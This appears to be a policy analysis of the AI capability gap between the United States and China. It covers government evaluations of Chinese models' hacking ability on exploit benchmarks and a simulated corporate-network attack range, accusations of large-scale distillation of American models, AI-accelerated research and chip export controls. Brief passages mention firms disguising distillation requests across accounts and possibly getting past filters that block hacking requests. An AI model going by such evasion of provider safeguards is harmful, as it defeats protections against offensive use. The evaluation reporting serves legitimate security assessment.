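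CAISI's next full assessment was of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. This does not establish that China gained two months on the United States between April and June. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench (42 per cent to 44), and CAISI's table for the new assessment has no test of abstract reasoning, one of the areas where DeepSeek did worst.

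### Hacking

CAISI and AISI have both concentrated on hacking, which they and many security agencies consider one of the most pressing dangers of advanced AI. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the more detailed comparison over time. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually required an expert with at least 10 years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

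The models did worse on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI ran each model 10 times. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new.

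AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The summary slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro on the cyber range, which must have been more than 7 months. The 2025 figures come from internal tests, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing is due to changes in the tests.

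The lag may be longer on the cyber range because open-weight models can look strong on narrow tasks but generalise less well than closed ones, as Clark suspects in *Import AI 465*. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI is more cautious. It can't tell from the results whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. It also treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges.

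Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. Axios reported that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the launch, was much less favorable. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. This estimate is less certain than those for other models.

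Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which suggests distillation as a possible explanation. The American models achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

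In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in 6 and 7. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone had given it a way in. A real network might be harder to attack, because the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

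These gaps are large, but they may reflect a lag of only a few months. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had placed level with an American model from February 2026. On ExploitBench, it scored far below the 57 per cent that CAISI had recorded for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April. American models therefore probably passed Kimi K3's level three to five months before its release. Much of the remaining gap comes from how quickly American models improved in the spring and summer.

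Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, also report that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They are comparing the kind of attack each model can carry out, and the two may not be equally good. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

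In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry derives Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months from GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index. The figure is at the upper end of AISI's range. The gap could have grown since July, but it could equally have stayed the same, because Epoch and AISI used different tests.

### Widening or narrowing?

Brand and Lambert read CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro as showing a widening gap. AISI reported two months later that the gap was narrowing. CAISI itself wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which suggests a fairly steady lag. It did not describe the gap as widening.

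The chart measures the gap in points, while AISI measures it in months, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, so the American frontier must have been at roughly 800 points in August 2025. By April 2026 it had reached 1,260, rising by an average of about 55 points a month. If it had risen more slowly before then, the gap in points would have grown even if the lag in months stayed the same.

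The institutes also tested different things. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is an average over five areas, while AISI tested only hacking. Sorting the 2026 results by model removes most of the disagreement.

| Chinese model | Tests | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five areas | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
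| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, cyber range | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Both institutes matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of the same American model. Their results suggest that Chinese models now take less time to reach the same level of hacking ability as American models than they did in 2025, but that the absolute gap in ability had widened by the summer of 2026. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April, which were among the largest it had seen. If Chinese developers take longer to match those jumps than they took to match earlier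 advances, the lag will grow again.

### Objections to the tests

Nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench is a fair test, because CAISI has not published the tasks. Publishing them would remove the main advantage of a private test. CAISI has promised a detailed description, which would help outsiders assess the test's design but not the individual tasks.

A more serious problem is *elicitation*, which means giving a model the prompts, tools and time it needs to show its full ability. CAISI and AISI test many models with the same simple setup, whereas a company that sells a coding model trains it to work with particular software. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's 2025 scores for DeepSeek on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were "off by a wide margin" from accepted results. CAISI's scores on several question-and-answer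 tests, however, were close to DeepSeek's own. The wording of a prompt can also matter. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics when it tested GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', but says it controls the tools and budgets so that models are comparable. AISI says it probably underestimates open models slightly because it did not tune its setup for them. It is less clear whether such errors make the gap between countries look larger or smaller, since American models also perform somewhat worse without their usual software. Brand and Lambert agree that the benchmarks are imperfect, but Brand thinks open models are closer to the frontier than their scores indicate, while Lambert thinks they are further away.

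A related objection is that the institutes cap how many tokens (small pieces of text) a model may use on a task, so a model that needs to think at length may run out before it succeeds. AISI checked this by raising the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and using its full set of 96 tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed models. The check did not cover The Last Ones, where the limit is 100 million tokens, so Kimi K3's average of 17 steps may still underestimate its ability.

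China could also object that an American agency is evaluating a rival's models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties, which include evaluating "adversary" systems and working to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

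This is a good reason to distrust the press releases, but the measurements show less sign of bias. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese models. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking came first in a mathematics test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. AISI's independent tests of GLM-5.2 support CAISI's finding on hacking. Beijing might not regard AISI as neutral either, since Britain is an American ally and AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. For a treaty, the two governments would probably need tests that Chinese evaluators had helped to design and could run themselves.

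## Copying and unreleased models

A test score measures what a model can do, but not how its developer built it or what unreleased models the developer has. Negotiators who rely on test scores could therefore underestimate the American lead for two reasons. If Chinese developers have kept pace partly by copying American models, they would need longer to catch up without copying than their current lag suggests. If American developers hold back their best models for longer than Chinese developers do, the lag between the two countries' best models is longer than the lag between their released ones.

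### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The student's developer needs only those answers, which any paying customer can get, and not the teacher's parameters, code or training data.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents on the practice. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described a more systematic process. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other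 than Chinese, then refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to a company short of chips because it pays for an expensive query only once and can reuse the answer as data.

Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model, but it can't reproduce everything the teacher model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. The student model learns from the teacher's answers to the questions it was asked, so the student may be weak elsewhere. A developer that relied on distillation alone would be unlikely to overtake the teacher. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

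These papers are weak evidence about how China's best models came so close to America's. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Meituan were still using GPT-4o as a teacher in February 2026, more than a year after DeepSeek had nearly matched it on standard tests, so they were saving effort rather than copying a frontier model. A company that was copying one in breach of its supplier's terms would be unlikely to publish a paper about it.

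### Accusations and replies

American companies have complained about distillation since the first Chinese reasoning models came out. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface in 2024. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI official, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a wide scale, and Google reported a growing number of similar attempts on Gemini.

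The companies are well placed to detect this because they can see which accounts send unusual numbers of requests and what those requests have in common. But they can't see how the answers are used, so they can tell from their records that someone collected data but not how much a Chinese model gained from it. They also compete with the companies they accuse.

The US government took up the complaint in April, when a White House memo quoted by PC Gamer accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". In July, soon after the launch of Kimi K3, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had trained the model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Decoder. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports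 that Beijing rejected the accusations as baseless and called American threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying".

Even if Kratsios is right, copying Claude Fable 5 can explain only part of Kimi K3's capabilities. By scaling01's figures, Fable had been on the market for at most seven weeks when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. That is enough time to collect Fable's answers and use them in post-training, but almost certainly not to train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. Earlier Claude models could have contributed more.

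On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, the advisory accuses the companies of extracting billions of tokens, over millions of interactions, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies listed the models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests across different accounts and platforms. Risk analysts at RANE (2026) judged the accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to be the most serious.

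According to CyberInsider, the agencies also claimed that distillation was central to these companies' development strategy and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The volume of data better fits a narrower claim, that distillation helped mainly in post-training. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so billions would be a very small part of the total, but a few billion well-chosen tokens in post-training could make a large difference to how well a model reasons, writes code or uses tools.

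Chinese officials have not denied that distillation happens. American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, and AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique. The Chinese side was open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is legal and common in other countries too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not tell companies to distil American models. Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters.

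The two sides differ most over how much distillation matters. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the American security company CrowdStrike and a critic of Beijing, also called theft through distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

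### Telling copying from independent work

A model trained mainly on answers from American models should be weak wherever those models refuse to answer. Kimi K3 fits this pattern, since it was strong at programming and office work but far behind at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of advanced hacking. The government institutes had tested the American models with those filters off.

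Copying explains other results less well. Kimi K3 also did badly on FrontierMath, although American developers do not block questions about mathematics. Moonshot may have put most of its effort into the work that customers pay for. GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits is even harder to explain by copying, because Anthropic had offered that ability only to selected users, in Claude Mythos Preview, and filtered it in its public models. Z.ai might have got past the filters, but its engineers are at least as likely to have developed much of the skill themselves.

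Original methods are better evidence of independence, because a developer can't learn a new training method from the answers of a rival's model if the rival doesn't use the method or won't describe it. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek described a preliminary version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, without first imitating worked examples. OpenAI had already shown that a reasoning model was possible but had not published how to train one. DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI that the goal was reachable. That is a form of diffusion, but no filter on OpenAI's servers could have prevented it.

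This test is less helpful for Kimi K3, which Interconnects attributed to familiar methods used at a larger scale. Still, a company cannot learn how to run a training job of that size from distilled answers. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of the model's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources. She also compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests, where high scores may not reflect real learning.

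The clearest test would be to cut off access. Kratsios predicts that as American developers get better at detecting distillation, companies that build on it will prove to have fragile foundations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). There is little sign of this so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out six weeks after the September advisory and matched, on one index, an American model less than two months old. But Moonshot could have trained it on answers collected earlier, and outsiders don't know how well American companies have blocked the traffic. A successful block might not show in Chinese models' scores until 2027.

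On this evidence, Chinese companies have probably collected the outputs of American models on a large scale, but this copying is better described as one of several factors affecting the capability gap than as the main one. Nobody has published a measurement of how much it contributes.

### Why dependence matters in a bargain

A follower that relies on diffusion slows down after the leader stops, but not immediately. If American companies kept selling access to their existing models during a pause, Chinese developers could keep distilling those models until their own were nearly as capable. After that, they would have to rely on their own research.

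The American accusation is therefore awkward for Washington, because it implies that the United States could pause at less risk than the calendar lag suggests. If distillation is the main reason China has kept up, China would need a long time to close the rest of the gap on its own. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, as Beijing maintains, an American pause would be riskier for the United States. China's promise to pause would then also be worth more, because China would be giving up progress it could have made alone.

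American developers can also stop distillation without a treaty, by withholding models or blocking suspicious accounts. If Chinese developers then fell behind, Washington would learn that its lead was more secure than it had thought. But Beijing would have a new reason to build up its own research before agreeing to any limit.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Nobody can distil a model they can't query, and outsiders usually can't measure such a model either. Anthropic gave selected users Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and about two months later it began selling the public Claude Fable 5, which was nearly as capable by scaling01's estimates. The full delay was longer, because Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before April. This is a single case, and other companies may release their models after shorter or longer delays.

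Counting unreleased models can change estimates of how fast AI is progressing, as well as how capable it is. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines a chart of Anthropic's models. Including the company's internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the old pace to about 1.9. The public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, but that reading doesn't fit once the internal models are included.

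Much less is public about what Chinese developers hold back. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro online 12 days before it published the weights, but outsiders don't know how long it had been using the model by then. Companies trying to win customers from stronger rivals have good reason to release quickly. But a company or ministry could keep a strong model secret, and American negotiators could not rule that out by looking at leaderboards.

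The effect on the gap depends on the difference between the two countries' delays:

lag between laboratories = public lag + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose the public lag is four months, and American companies hold models for two months before release while Chinese companies hold theirs for half a month. The actual lag between the companies is then five and a half months. The public lag is accurate if both sides wait equally long, and it overstates the American lead if Chinese companies wait longer.

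### AI that speeds up AI research

The delay matters more if a laboratory can use its unreleased models to build the next ones. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure describes who does the work, and a company could hand a quarter of its research to AI without making faster progress.

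The nonprofit evaluator METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

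The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

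Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a sensible precaution if rivals learn from disclosures. The redactions also deprive governments of evidence they would need to judge how fast the gap is growing.

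On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the policy requires a year's progress to equal two years' at the earlier pace, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The company can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. It based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Fast progress appeals to investors, but a false statement in a prospectus would expose Anthropic to lawsuits.

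Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026).

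AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research very much. A reader of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if half the work is not coding and none of it can be skipped, even instant coding can only double the output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much more AI would have to do for overall progress to double. Training compute has not sped up, so improvements in algorithms would have to come two to three times as fast. Those improvements depend on both experiments and researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment,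 calls the estimate very uncertain.

Anthropic and DeepMind may both be right about themselves, since they could differ in how well they use AI. Also, an outside evaluator measured one, while the other measured itself. Nothing comparable is public about any Chinese developer.

### What a doubling does to a six-month lead

Suppose the leader scores 170 on a capability index and has been gaining 14 points a year, the recent pace of the best models on Epoch's index. The follower is six months behind, so it scores 163. The leader's AI then doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year. The follower gets the same boost six months later, when its own models are good enough to provide it.

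| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 163 | 7 points | 6 months |
| 3 | 177 | 166.5 | 10.5 points | 6 months |
| 6 | 184 | 170 | 14 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 198 | 184 | 14 points | 6 months |

The follower falls no further behind in time, but the gap in ability doubles. At METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, the gap would grow to 9.8 points. If the leader holds back its best model for two months, the amount of progress hidden from the public also grows, from about 2.3 points at the old pace to 4.7 at the new one.

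If the follower's research never speeds up, the first three rows of the table stay the same, and the scores differ only after six months. By month 12 the follower would have 177 points instead of 184, leaving it 21 points and nine months behind the leader. During the first six months, neither government could tell from test scores whether the lag would hold.

Faster progress also makes slow inspections riskier. A hidden programme that inspectors take seven months to find would gain about 8 points at the old pace and about 16 at double that pace.

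## Chips, computing power and investment

A developer can keep a model secret, but training one takes chips and electricity, which are easier to count. *Input accounting* estimates what each country will be able to build from its resources, chiefly chips, money, engineers and power. This method can forecast further ahead than test scores can because new chip factories take years to build, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out. However, it is hard to estimate capability from resources. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet its best public models are only months ahead.

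### Shares of the world's compute

Analysts count AI chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would perform as many operations per second. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including Chinese-made chips.

Epoch derives these shares from customs records and domestic production data, and customs records can be badly wrong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

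China's share also depends on which chips are counted as Chinese. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that by the end of 2025 China had legally imported or produced about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, out of about 22 million worldwide, or 5 per cent. Adding Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips raises that to between 8 and 9 per cent. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Measured in gigawatts of power, China's share is higher, at around 11 per cent according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, probably in part because Chinese chips use more electricity per operation.

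An older estimate, published by Epoch AI in May 2025, put China's share of the world's AI cluster performance at 15 per cent. But that dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's clusters, according to *US vs China*, a site that compares the two countries' AI statistics, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the dataset's Chinese figures as lower bounds. The drop from 15 to 10 per cent is therefore not evidence that China is losing ground.

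World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that pace, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute has as much as its rival had about 20 months earlier. New supply has grown more slowly since its surge in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Investment and training runs

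The gap in private investment looks even larger. *US vs China*, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to one. Private investment leaves out state funds and what established companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits, so the ratio probably exaggerates the difference in resources. A forecaster replying to *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a forum post about Huawei's hardware, estimated that American companies spend only four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts.

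Chinese developers also have less income to reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Analysts estimate a model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters it uses per token by the number of training tokens, and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. American companies rarely publish these figures, so analysts make rougher estimates from the number of chips and the length of training. One such estimate, from Epoch, is that Grok 4 took over 100 times the compute of Kimi K2 Thinking.

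The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models, according to Poleg. A limit on training that bound only these two countries would therefore cover almost all of that compute for now.

### Where China gets its chips

Chinese developers have four sources of compute: domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity abroad.

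Huawei is the largest domestic supplier. An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculations, and fast memory to feed it. Most advanced chips use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the logic. China makes very little HBM, so memory currently limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production by tracing each supply of memory:

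| Huawei chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. That share could be as high as 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

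Huawei's logic chips also lag behind Nvidia's. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the Taiwanese company TSMC fits 224 million for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips into one system. Its next design links 8,192 chips, but distant chips communicate more slowly than neighbouring ones, so performance depends heavily on software.

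That software is immature. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's more recent claim to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, Chinese developers can already train large models on Chinese hardware, though perhaps at a high cost. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them.

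China's legal chip imports have depended on changing American rules. Between 2024 and April 2025, China bought nearly $18 billion of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the controls of the time. Those chips had the combined computing power of only about 220,000 H100s. In January 2026 Washington opened the way for sales of the much stronger H200. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so three million would also exceed all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. But Beijing restricts imports too, and in April 2026 Epoch was unsure how much the looser American rules had changed shipments.

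Smuggling may have supplied a third of China's compute. Epoch AI estimated the amount smuggled in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a guess influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the likely volume each one handles. The two methods give about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

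A later figure also suggests a large trade. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That is nearly nine times the power capacity that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates for Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

Rented capacity is the least-known source of Chinese developers' computing power. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian or Indonesian data centre without importing any. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article from May, American rules put no cap on this, and cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Estimates of China's share of computing power that count only chips inside the country therefore understate what Chinese developers can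 use, by an unknown amount.

### Export controls from 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that covered the whole Chinese AI industry, not only the armed forces. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* attributes this broad scope to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian technology companies so closely to the armed forces that narrower sanctions can't separate them.

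The first version of the export controls had two large gaps. It relied too much on the speed of connections between chips, which chipmakers could reduce or understate, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. It also underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. BIS tightened the thresholds in October 2023. A month earlier, Huawei had released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, well ahead of the 14- to 16-nanometre level at which the controls were meant to hold China.

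In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM and, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports, added 140 entities to its blacklist. Chinese firms had expected the new rules, and Epoch estimates that they bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months before the rules took effect. Huawei also got roughly $500 million of logic wafers from TSMC through another company. Much of Huawei's production in 2025 and 2026 has used these stocks, so the full effect of the memory controls is arriving about two years late.

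The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened the rules. It blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January. On January 15, 2026, BIS began to consider applications to sell the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licences. Quartz (2026) reported that some subsidiaries may already have bought Blackwell chips, Nvidia's 2025 generation, without licences.

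Chinese companies could still legally rent chips overseas. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to control such rentals, though an earlier version had stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the Bureau of Industry and Security had begun to map how Chinese companies rent these chips.

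The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes most of this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles, and linked data centres count as one. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Chinese companies may still be able to rent small batches of chips to run models, but a frontier training run takes tens of thousands.

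Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence to continue. If they don't, they face restrictions on future chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

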